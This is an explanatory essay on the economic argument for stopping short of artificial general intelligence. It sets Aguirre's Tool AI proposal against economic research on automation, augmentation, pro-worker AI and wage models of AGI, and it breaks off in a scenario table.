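# Augmenting workers or replacing them: the economic case for forgoing AGI

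## What is the economic case for stopping short of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all paid work on its own, at least as well as people do. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build it. The economic case for forgoing AGI is that society would give up little by not building it. On this view, AI tools under human direction could bring most of the discoveries and growth that AGI would, and would make human work more valuable, whereas AGI would replace workers.

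The best-known version of this case comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build AI smarter than people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on governments to close the "gates" to AGI and encourage powerful, controllable tools instead. His main reasons are the risks of losing control of AGI, of war, and of power gathering in very few hands. He uses the economic argument to answer the obvious objection that AGI's benefits are too large to give up. That argument matters less to someone who expects AGI to end in catastrophe, and would forgo it at almost any economic cost, than to someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and will want to know the cost first.

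In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed the essay with *A Better Path for AI*, which its newsletter *Pope Leo XIV on AI* describes as a framework for building tools that augment people rather than replace them. The framework also draws on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose backers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. AI-safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI also back the declaration, and the promise of protecting work helps explain their alliance with the unions.

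### Which systems count as tools

Aguirre argues that "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI because it leaves open which humans and which abilities. He defines AGI as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks people are so effective, and so unlike existing software, because they combine all three. He uses the term "Tool AI" for AI that people can control and that lacks full autonomy, full generality or full intelligence.

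Aguirre gives examples in *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, has superhuman ability but can do only one thing. A bot that bids in auctions acts without supervision, but it is neither general nor especially clever. A passive question-answering system, which Aguirre calls an "oracle", can be both broad and very capable, but it remains a tool because people decide what to do with its answers. Since an oracle combines two of the three properties, he thinks it would take much more effort to manage than AlphaGo. He doesn't claim that tools are safe in themselves, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

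The boundary is less clear on ability. The essay's summary reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top human capability, and the chapter includes general systems "at human but not superhuman level" among the useful things that would still be available. An autonomous system as good as an average accountant, and equally good at most other office work, would fall short of the top human standard but could still do most accountants' jobs. Employers seldom need the best accountant in the world, so ordinary human-level ability is the threshold that matters for wages.

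### Human control, tools and agents

The tools Aguirre proposes must stay under "meaningful human control", which means that people are central to what the system does and make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, its makers must also guarantee limits on what it can do. They would have to state the probability of a given failure and justify that figure, as engineers already do in other safety-critical industries. The most ambitious guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. In March 2025 Aguirre thought such proofs were feasible for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend them to much more complex ones. He also favours systems that combine several AI components with ordinary software under human monitoring, so that only the whole is both general and highly capable.

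An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little or no human involvement. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a function reads the result, fits it into the program and decides what comes next. A coding agent given a bug report searches the code, writes the change, runs the tests and returns a finished repair. Tools and agents overlap in Aguirre's scheme, though people often use the two words as opposites. The bidding bot is an agent, but he places it among the least problematic systems because all it can do is bid. He wants to keep out agents that are also general and as able as a person.

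He wrote that most AI systems at the time worked with deep human involvement. In the same essay he noted that the major companies were investing heavily in autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". His picture of Tool AI therefore fitted the products of early 2025 better than the products those companies were trying to build.

### The idea before Aguirre

The hope of a partnership between people and computers is much older than today's AI companies. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He had recorded his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over those tasks while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He did not expect this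 arrangement to last forever, since machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he guessed that the interim might last ten years or five hundred. Aguirre would similarly let humanity build more independent systems later, once it knows how to do so safely.

The phrase "tool AI" comes from an argument about safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people worried about superhuman AI look at Google Maps, which finds a better route than the driver could but only displays it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that leaving the last step to a human does little good if the plan is too complicated for the human to check. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen added the economic objection that agents would outcompete tools. Much of this debate took place on the forum LessWrong,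 whose *Tool AI* page lists contributions as recent as February 2026, including a 2024 essay by Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI with Aguirre. Wages hardly figured in the early debate, but FLI's version connects the control of AI to the question of who will still have work.

### Complements and substitutes

In economics, automation means a machine takes over a task that people used to do. Augmentation means a machine makes people more productive at tasks they keep, or lets them do tasks they could not do before. AI complements labour if more or better AI raises the value of an hour of human work, and substitutes for labour if it lowers that value.

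Both automation and augmentation can either complement workers or substitute for them. Software that takes over a lawyer's document search automates a task, but it may make the lawyer's time more valuable by freeing it for court. Software that doubles every translator's output augments all of them, but if customers want no more translation than before, half the translators are no longer needed. This is one reason economists analyse a job as a bundle of tasks.

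Aguirre's argument rests on four premises. The claim that forgoing AGI would cost little depends on tools delivering most of the gains. The claim that it would be good for workers depends on two more premises, that tools complement labour and that AGI substitutes for it. The fourth is that society can actually have the tools without AGI, and the whole argument has no practical use if it can't.

### Tools can deliver most of the gains

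Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" if AI development stops short of AGI. He thinks people have barely begun to use the systems they already have. Many of the most impressive systems are narrow, including those that recognise speech, generate images or make scientific predictions, and plenty of designs lie between the totally narrow and the fully general. He also expects the industry to survive limits on computing power, with heavy demand for specialised chips and companies investing in making smaller models better and more varied.

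He argues that nuclear physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist because it already has human ones, and that medicine will speed up if biologists and chemists get powerful tools. This assumes that physicists lack tools, but a field may equally lack physicists, or the hours for them to read what the tools produce. Where human attention is the bottleneck, systems that work unattended would add far more than better tools for the same number of people. It would therefore count against the premise if autonomous systems reached important results that well-equipped human teams with similar computing power and time did not, or if estimates showed that growth depends heavily on taking people out of the process.

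Aguirre concedes that without AGI, the cure for all diseases will take longer, and he calls the delay "a real cost". He does not say there how long the delay would be, although a cancer treatment that comes fifty years late is a much greater loss than one that comes five years late. He argues that medical advances would be of little use if AI-driven instability led to global conflict or the collapse of society, and that humanity can still build AGI later if it proves necessary. These are reasons to accept the delay, but they do not show that the loss from it would be small.

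### Tools complement workers

Aguirre argues that well-governed tools make human experts and institutions more effective without replacing them. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, similarly argued in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI need not destroy jobs and could extend expertise to more workers. Even so, some workers would lose out. A nurse who can treat cases that once needed a doctor is worth more per hour, but the doctor may be worth less because his or her skill is no longer so scarce.

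Giving experts a good tool does not reliably help them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) calls for AI that collaborates with doctors, teachers, lawyers and builders. As a warning about automation overreach, it describes an MIT study of radiologists who used a diagnostic program called CheXpert. The program outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, yet the radiologists' accuracy fell when they used it. This result also weakens the argument for tools that assist experts. If doctors do worse with the program than alone, and the program alone does better than most doctors, a hospital has a reason to stop combining them, and it may keep the program instead of the doctor.

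Self-driving vehicles are a harder case still. They could eliminate millions of driving jobs with few complementary benefits for the drivers, according to *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). Yet a robot taxi is a narrow system that can only drive, so it passes Aguirre's test for a tool if its makers can guarantee its limits. Narrow systems are easier to control, but they can still replace workers whose whole job is the one task the system performs.

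If AGI is forbidden, Aguirre expects AI agents to replace far fewer jobs wholesale, "but huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years". He says past automation made goods cheaper while dividing workers into those who stayed on, generally with more skill and better pay, and those whose labour was worth little. To prevent widespread hardship, he thinks society would probably need some form of universal basic income or assets, along with a cultural shift towards rewarding human-centred work that is hard for machines.

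After these concessions, the premise is only that tools would displace people more slowly and less completely than AGI would. Evidence against this would be pay or hiring falling, at something like the pace Aguirre fears from AGI, across many occupations where the AI is still narrow or closely supervised. The premise is also in tension with the claim that tools would bring most of the benefits, because counting more capable systems as tools makes that claim easier to believe but makes it harder to believe that tools won't displace workers.

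### AGI would substitute for workers

The argument here depends on generality. A machine that does one job leaves its former workers free to move to another that still needs people. A system with autonomy, generality and human-level ability could do the new job as well, which is why Aguirre says the combination would let digital systems replace people "wholesale". He believes the companies also see AGI as the ultimate automation technology, and want it so they can capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating away the cost of labour.

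A natural objection is that workers prospered after machines took over most farm work. Someone in the late eighteenth century might well have predicted mass poverty from that change, since nearly all work was farm work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that real income per worker in the United States is now about 25 times what it was then, and that labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. The article allows that AI may take a different path. One reason it might is that farm machines could not do the factory and office jobs that farmhands moved into, whereas AGI might be able to do the new jobs too.

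The history of farming therefore shows that machines can take most existing jobs without impoverishing workers. It is weaker evidence about machines that can also take the jobs that come next. For those machines, we would want evidence that people keep some kinds of work even when AI could do it, because customers prefer a human or because computing power is too scarce to use for everything. Rising wages in an economy already full of human-level autonomous systems would answer the question, but too late to inform the decision to build them.

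### Society can choose

Aguirre cites as precedents the technologies that governments already restrain, including nuclear weapons, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. He thinks policing AI is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He proposes caps on computing power, regulation that tightens with risk, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties he identifies. He says the obstacle is a lack of political and social will.

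*A Better Path* takes up the same theme. Its launch announcement, which Donline (2026), a signatory of the declaration, reposted, promises "market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents" and also describes Tool AI as "economically competitive". These claims are in slight tension, since a product that wins customers unaided needs no special incentives. A charitable reading is that agents look cheap only because their developers do not pay for the damage they cause, and that liability would correct the price. If firms still preferred general agents at that price, forgoing them would require prohibition.

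Forgoing AGI while keeping AI tools also requires that the two be technically separable. Someone could turn a very capable, legally permitted oracle into a general agent by writing a short program that repeatedly converts its answer into an action and feeds the result back as the next question. If that step remains easy and works well, regulators will have to watch what a great many users do with a model as well as what a few companies train.

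The precedents on Aguirre's list are of limited help in judging whether governments would be willing to forbid AGI, because few of those technologies offered private companies a return close to the one he attributes to AGI. A government that forbids AGI asks its own firms to give up that return and has to trust that other governments are asking the same of theirs.

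## What decides whether a technology complements workers or replaces them?

Two of Aguirre's four premises are that AI tools complement workers and that AGI would replace them. Both assume that a technology's design largely determines its effect on workers. Economists disagree about whether it does, which matters because a government can ban a type of technology much more easily than it can prevent wages from falling.

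### Tasks and the wage bill

Most of the economists in this dispute use the task model, which treats a product as the result of many tasks that people or machines perform. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of a shirt. People or machines have to design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the cloth, keep the accounts and get the shirt to a shop. Automation moves one of these tasks from people to machines. Technology can also add tasks at which people have the advantage, as when textile firms took up computerised design and new methods of market research.

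The total that an industry pays its workers is its wage bill:

wage bill = value added × labour share

An industry's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. The labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers.

Automation pushes the wage bill in two directions. It lowers the labour share because machines take over some of the tasks the industry used to pay people to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Automation also cuts costs, which lets the industry produce more and raises demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over. This is the productivity effect. Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and pays 60 percent of it to workers. If automation cuts their share to 50 percent, value added has to reach $120 million before workers as a group earn what they did before.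 If it reaches only $110 million, the wage bill falls from $60 million to $55 million, even though the industry has become more productive.

A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than a brilliant one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are just good enough to replace people but save little money "so-so technologies", and automated customer service is one of their examples. Less capable AI won't necessarily be better for workers, then. If a chatbot already does a clerk's job slightly more cheaply, a much better chatbot may raise the demand for labour, provided it leaves other tasks for people.

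New tasks raise both value added and the labour share, so they have no such downside for labour as a whole. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the rise in the labour share the reinstatement effect. In the simplest version of their model, tasks lie on a line of length one, from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I and people do the rest, so the labour share is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers get 60 percent. Automation that moves I to 0.5 cuts this to 50 percent, and new tasks that move N to 1.1 bring it back to 60 percent (the oldest tasks drop off the other end of the line). Workers keep their share only if new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones.

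In the United States, new tasks for workers roughly offset the effect of automation on the demand for labour for about forty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced that demand by 0.48 percent a year (displacement), while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent (reinstatement). From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in the wage bill per person fell from 2.5 percent a year to 1.33 percent.

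These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the change in each industry's labour share, subtract what changes in wages and the cost of capital can explain, and attribute an unexplained fall to automation and an unexplained rise to new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained the power to charge higher prices and keep the profits, it would count some of the resulting fall in labour share as automation. However, they find that the estimates are consistent with separate measures of automation and new work across industries.

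The mechanisation of American farming also shifted production and employment towards industry, which already relied more on labour. The labour share in agriculture fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between 1850 and 1870, while the labour share in industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Overall demand for labour grew, although farm machinery by itself was hard on farm workers.

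### Five kinds of technological change

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the most detailed attempt to say which technologies help workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technological change into five kinds, which they illustrate mostly with examples from electricians' work.

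| Kind of change | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a blood test | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
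| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need people who can plan and install them | Up | Up |

A better cable stripper could hurt electricians. If every electrician installs cable twice as fast, the price of installation falls. If it falls by more than output rises, electricians earn less, although workers elsewhere may gain from the cheaper service.

The problem with expertise-levelling tools is that they make expertise less scarce, as with the doctor whose cases a nurse could take over. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that expertise commands a high wage only if the work requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn the guard's job in a few days.

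Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imagined AI tools for aircraft mechanics, a certified trade with median pay of $79,000 in 2024. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through every inspection and repair. Airlines would no longer have a reason to pay for a mechanic's training, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more people. The AMT Assistant (AMT stands for aviation maintenance technician) works with a trained mechanic, suggesting tests and procedures, filling in paperwork and helping with rare faults the mechanic could not diagnose alone. It also lets junior mechanics do work that only senior ones could do before, which helps the juniors but may hurt the seniors. AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field that employs hardly anyone yet.

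Only Liftoff is unambiguously good for workers, since it creates demand for new expertise without making anyone's existing skills less valuable. But this is because Acemoglu and colleagues assume there are almost no spacecraft mechanics to compete with. They admit that in a few years today's trainees may resent a "Liftoff II" that makes it even easier for others to enter the field.

All three tools are narrow, like the robot taxi, so a ban on AGI would allow them all, including the one that ruins the trade.

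The economist Joshua Gans objects to the whole scheme in *WTF is pro-worker AI*. He notes a tension in the definition, which requires a technology to expand workers' capabilities and also make their expertise more valuable, although expertise tends to lose value as more people acquire it. He adds that education is itself expertise-levelling. Universal schooling ended the premium people once earned for being able to read and write, and nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. His example is a good reason not to treat "unambiguously pro-worker" as the standard a technology has to meet. Acemoglu and colleagues don't quite do so, since they accept that technologies outside the definition can still be desirable, but they want governments to favour the ones inside it.

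New tasks may also go to different people from those who lost the old ones. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was skilled factory and office work open to people without a degree. After 1980, automation removed many such jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. A machine operator gains little from new demand for data scientists unless he or she can retrain as one.

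### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made an earlier and more political argument for augmentation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that this test encouraged engineers to build machines that imitate people when they could have built machines that do what people cannot.

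His main concern is bargaining power. A company that depends on its employees' knowledge has to pay them and listen to them, because it cannot own what they know. Once that knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and manage without the employees. The output of a fully automated economy could still be shared widely, but people no longer needed for production could do little if those in control later decided to share less. Concentrated wealth also tends to bring concentrated political power. The trap is that the majority could end up with little of either and be unable to change its position.

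Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than imitation. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines that did all the work of the ancient Greeks, from making clay pots to burning incense over the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure, but still only clay pots and no antibiotics. Most of the value created since then came from goods and services that even ancient kings could not buy, and those brought new occupations with them. The aeroplane created the job of pilot, and when jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, demand for flights grew so much that airlines needed more pilots.

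The story of Daedalus is persuasive about machines that carry out a fixed list of existing tasks, but much less so about AGI. Daedalus's machines left the Greeks with pots and incense because nobody, human or machine, went on to invent anything better. A system that could do nearly all paid work could also research, design and make new products. Brynjolfsson has good evidence that new goods matter more than cheaper old ones, but that doesn't mean people have to invent or produce them. The argument about bargaining power does not have this weakness, and if anything gets stronger as the machines become more general.

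Brynjolfsson reaches a different conclusion from Aguirre. He writes that "the solution is not to slow down technology" and recommends removing the tax advantages and other incentives that favour automation. He also doubts that officials could determine in advance which technologies augment people, since most technologies both augment people and automate some of their work, and much depends on how firms use them.

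### One worker's automation is another's opportunity

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reject the premise that building machines to imitate people is bad for workers. They argue that automating a scarce, well-paid skill can open an occupation to everyone who lacked that skill.

In their model, making a product requires two tasks in equal amounts. Only specialists can do the first task well, while anyone can do the second. Splitting the tasks between two people wastes some effort, so before AI, firms hire only specialists, and each specialist does both tasks. Then an AI system arrives that can do the specialist task.

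In an illustrative example, there are two other workers for every specialist, and everyone has two hours to work. A specialist who does both tasks makes one unit and can earn up to 1. The others earn 0.6 elsewhere. With the AI system, all three workers spend both hours on the common task. Each would complete two units, but separating the tasks wastes 40 percent, which leaves 1.2. The AI system costs 30 percent of that, so 0.84 remains. If competition for workers passes all of it on to them, the specialist's pay falls from as much as 1 to 0.84, the other two workers' pay rises from 0.6 to 0.84 each, and total pay rises from 2.2 to 2.52. If everyone had already been a specialist, the same AI system would only have lowered pay, which is the Turing Trap. The outcome depends on how many people were shut out of the job because they lacked the skill that the machine now supplies.

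Agrawal and colleagues give the example of London taxi drivers, who used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. A phone can now give anyone the route. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but apps such as Uber let millions of other people earn money by driving. AI that diagnosed patients could similarly open up more work to nurses and paramedics. In a study they cite, machine translation increased eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent, though translators presumably lost some work.

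They also argue that technologies which augment people can be bad for many workers. Computers and the internet look more like augmentation than imitation, because they did things no human could do. But they mostly raised the productivity of well-educated people and increased inequality. On this account, a technology's effect on workers depends on whose skills it replaces and whose it makes more useful.

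These cases are plausible, and Agrawal and colleagues claim no more than that. They leave open whether such cases will be typical of AI and whether the owners of the AI will have enough market power to keep the gains. The disagreement is also partly about whose gains to count. Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss ride-hailing and accept that it opened the occupation to many people, but they do not call it pro-worker, because it lowered the value of what drivers had to sell. Average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018.

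Navigation software helped new taxi drivers because somebody still had to drive, but a robot taxi needs no driver. The Turing Transformation depends on there being a second task that machines cannot do, or cannot do cheaply enough.

### The same tool in different markets

The most sweeping objection comes from a November 2026 blog post, *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that AI's effect on labour depends on the economy, not on the AI. Whether a tool raises or lowers demand for workers depends on how much more people buy once the tool has made the product cheaper, and nobody can find that out by examining the tool.

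He gives the example of fertiliser, which makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Automation can have the opposite effect and increase the need for workers. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1865 that more efficient steam engines needed less coal for a given job but made coal worth using for many more jobs. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects the same of professional services. On a smaller scale, the economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist and runs an economics journal began to check many more of the articles his contributors cited once the internet spared him the walk to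 the library.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose labour is the only cost of making a product, and a tool halves the labour needed for each unit. Competition then halves the price. If the elasticity is *e* at every price, customers buy 2^*e* times as much. Each unit takes half the labour, so the demand for labour changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e* − 1).

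| Elasticity (*e*) | Purchases multiply by | Labour demand multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

With the same software, an industry that employed 1,000 people ends up with about 710 in one market and 1,410 in another. These figures assume that labour is the only cost, which overstates employment because the whole saving then goes into lower prices. If labour makes up only half the cost, halving the labour cost lowers the price by just a quarter, and the elasticity of demand must be about 2.4 for employment to hold steady.

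Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimates that the elasticity of US demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He explains that people gradually run out of uses for more of a product. When cloth is expensive, they buy a first set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes and then curtains, until they have cloth for nearly everything they want. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills employed more people. Once people had enough cloth, further improvements reduced employment.

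These estimates are very rough, as Bessen says, and cover only three industries, but they support Tadepalli's main point. The machines in cotton mills kept raising output per worker throughout, and their effect on employment reversed because customer demand had changed. AI could go through the same cycle faster. If it makes legal advice or accounting much cheaper within a few years, the extra demand that Slok expects may run out just as quickly.

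Tadepalli takes another example from an essay by David Oks. Cash machines took over the bank teller's most familiar task, but the number of tellers in the United States grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Cash machines increased the demand for bank branches, and the branches needed tellers. Then the iPhone made mobile banking possible, customers stopped visiting branches, and teller jobs declined. Tadepalli considers the iPhone a pro-worker technology by Acemoglu and colleagues' definition. That is debatable, because a banking app takes over some of what tellers did for customers, so fertiliser is the better example.

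Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that fertiliser is a labour-augmenting technology, which they already class as ambiguous, and that only new tasks pass their test. Tadepalli accepts that their framework allows for such ambiguities but complains that their rhetoric does not. His complaint applies to new tasks too, because a new product usually takes customers away from an old one. Cars, for example, created work for mechanics and took it from the people who shod and stabled horses.

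Some of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples support his view. They tentatively call a search tool for American patent examiners pro-worker, provided the examiners use the time they save for deeper analysis. The patent office could just as well use the tool to employ fewer examiners. They also consider an AI assistant for cleaners potentially pro-worker, but not Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers. They suspect the two use similar technology and say the difference is one of "intention rather than technology".

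### When no human task is left

Elastic demand can preserve employment only while each unit still takes some human labour. Suppose a tool cuts the labour per unit by 99 percent, and labour is again the only cost. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases grow a thousandfold and demand for labour rises tenfold. Real markets would run out of customers long before that, but employment can depend heavily on the last one percent. If machines do that part too, they still need electricity and chips, so the price stays above zero and customers buy a finite quantity. Because none of those units takes any human labour, demand for labour is zero whatever the elasticity.

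Technology has rarely replaced a whole occupation. Bessen followed 271 US census occupations from 1950 to 2010 and found only one, the lift operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. In nearly all the others, machines took over some of the tasks and left the rest to people. Chandar likewise argues in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that human work in general has survived because production has kept depending on some tasks that technology could not do.

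Workers whose occupation disappears can normally move to another, but Aguirre argues that AGI could do that one too. In the task model, AGI would move the point I along the line until it reached N. If machines could take over new tasks as soon as they appeared, those tasks would not restore the labour share, and wages would depend on whether computing power was scarce enough to leave people some of the work. The Turing Transformation also fails, because AGI could do both the common task and the specialist one.

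Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens the premise that tools complement workers much more than the premise that AGI would replace them. A government that bans AGI and encourages tools cannot know whether those tools will raise or lower the demand for nurses or programmers. It also can't separate good tools from bad ones by checking whether they assist or imitate people.

Opponents of AGI can still make the narrower claim that forgoing it leaves some necessary tasks for people to do. As long as those tasks remain, growing demand and new kinds of work can still help workers, as they did after the mechanisation of farming. But this doesn't guarantee many jobs or good pay. An industry will employ very few people if it needs one percent of its former labour per unit of output and its customers already have all they want.

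The narrower claim also depends partly on the economy. Even if a machine could do every task, people might still do some of them, since some customers may prefer a person and the law may require one. But if firms used AGI for nearly everything, the main remedy left would be the one Tadepalli favours, economic policy that shares the gains with workers. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power applies to that remedy, because the people who relied on its payments would have no work to withhold if those payments shrank.

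## What happens to wages if machines can do every job?

The main economic models of AGI partly support Aguirre's premise that it would substitute for workers, since in most versions workers' share of income falls towards zero. They are less clear about whether workers would end up poorer than before. Some of the worst outcomes occur well before machines can do every job, so a ban on AGI might not prevent them.

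### The wage ceiling

If a machine does a job as well as a person, no profit-seeking employer will pay the person more than the machine costs. Suppose AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $8 of computing and electricity. An accountant who asks for $40 an hour loses the work, and at $8 the employer has no reason to prefer one over the other. If the AI's cost falls to $4, so does the most the accountant can charge.

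The accountant could look for other work, such as being an electrician. But if a robot electrician costs $20 an hour, the accountant could earn no more than $20 an hour in that job. AGI limits wages in every job this way, so people can earn no more than the cost of automating whichever of their possible jobs is most expensive to automate.

The ceiling on wages is the cost of having AI do the same work, and it could be high. If an AI system could match a surgeon but used $1,000 of computing an hour, surgeons could go on earning what they do now, so AGI threatens wages only if it is also cheap.

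### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party should specialize in the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or teach ten lessons in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for each lesson it teaches, while a person gives up only one. As long as AI systems are scarce, they should draft contracts and people should teach.

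Comparative advantage determines who will do which work, but not what the work will pay. If an AI system takes six minutes to give a lesson and its time costs $300 an hour, a human tutor can charge at most $30 for the same lesson. If the price falls to $10 an hour, the tutor can charge at most $1. People have the same comparative advantage in both cases, and they may all have jobs in both.

Whether the tutor is poorer at $1 an hour depends on what he or she buys. The price of a contract has also fallen, from $3 to ten cents, so an hour of tutoring still pays for ten contracts. But it pays for much less of anything AI does not make cheaper, such as housing in a crowded city.

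### Wages when computing power keeps growing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what the ceiling means for a whole economy. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computing power, or "compute", including physical work done by computer-controlled machines. He assumes the supply of compute grows without limit. He also distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed in quantity without holding back growth. Hospitality and crafts may be supplementary, and he suspects academic economics is too.

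Comparative advantage does not stop machines from taking over bottleneck work. Suppose teaching were a bottleneck and people did all of it while machines did everything else. Compute would keep growing but the number of teachers would not, so lessons would become increasingly valuable until it became profitable to have machines teach too. From then on, teachers would earn what it costs to replace them with compute. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

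Wages then stop keeping pace with the economy. Output grows with compute, but no one's pay can exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them, so the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that total compute could eventually reach 10^54. Even billions of brains would add almost nothing to that. The same estimates suggest that the labour share could take a long time to fall that far, since he puts today's total compute at about 10^21, while eight billion brains come to nearly 10^26 even at the lower figure. The comparison is crude, because software may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

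Wages need not be near zero even if the labour share is. Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. Some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce the old way. In a competitive economy, wages outside the zone cannot be lower than what these workers would produce inside it, because otherwise it would be profitable to move people there.

The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and energy, it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument would then fail, although he expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources too. The proof also assumes that the economy before AGI has people but no compute. Today's workers earn more than they would in such an economy because they have machines and software to work with, and a zone without AGI would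 need those as well. The proof therefore sets a lower bound on wages, but that bound may be far below what people earn now.

Individual workers can also lose even if the total rises. If compute limits automation, firms automate gradually, and a trade's wages fall for a while each time machines take over one of its tasks. If knowledge is the limit, a discovery can let firms automate a task suddenly. Once machines can do every task in a trade, its workers lose the premium they earned for a scarce skill, and their pay drops at once to the cost of compute.

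### Wages can collapse before machines do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy that starts with plenty of capital (machines, buildings and equipment). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

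Automation raises wages at first but later lowers them, as workers crowd into the few tasks left. Automating another 1 percent of all tasks removes 2 percent of the remaining human work when machines can already do half of all tasks, but 20 percent when they can do 95 percent. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do ten-elevenths, when 9 percent of tasks still need people.

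Investment pushes wages back up, since more machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer by comparison. What happens to wages therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate this in four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | One percent of the remaining human tasks each year, but never all | They rise indefinitely |
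| AGI in 20 years | Everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | Everything after five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

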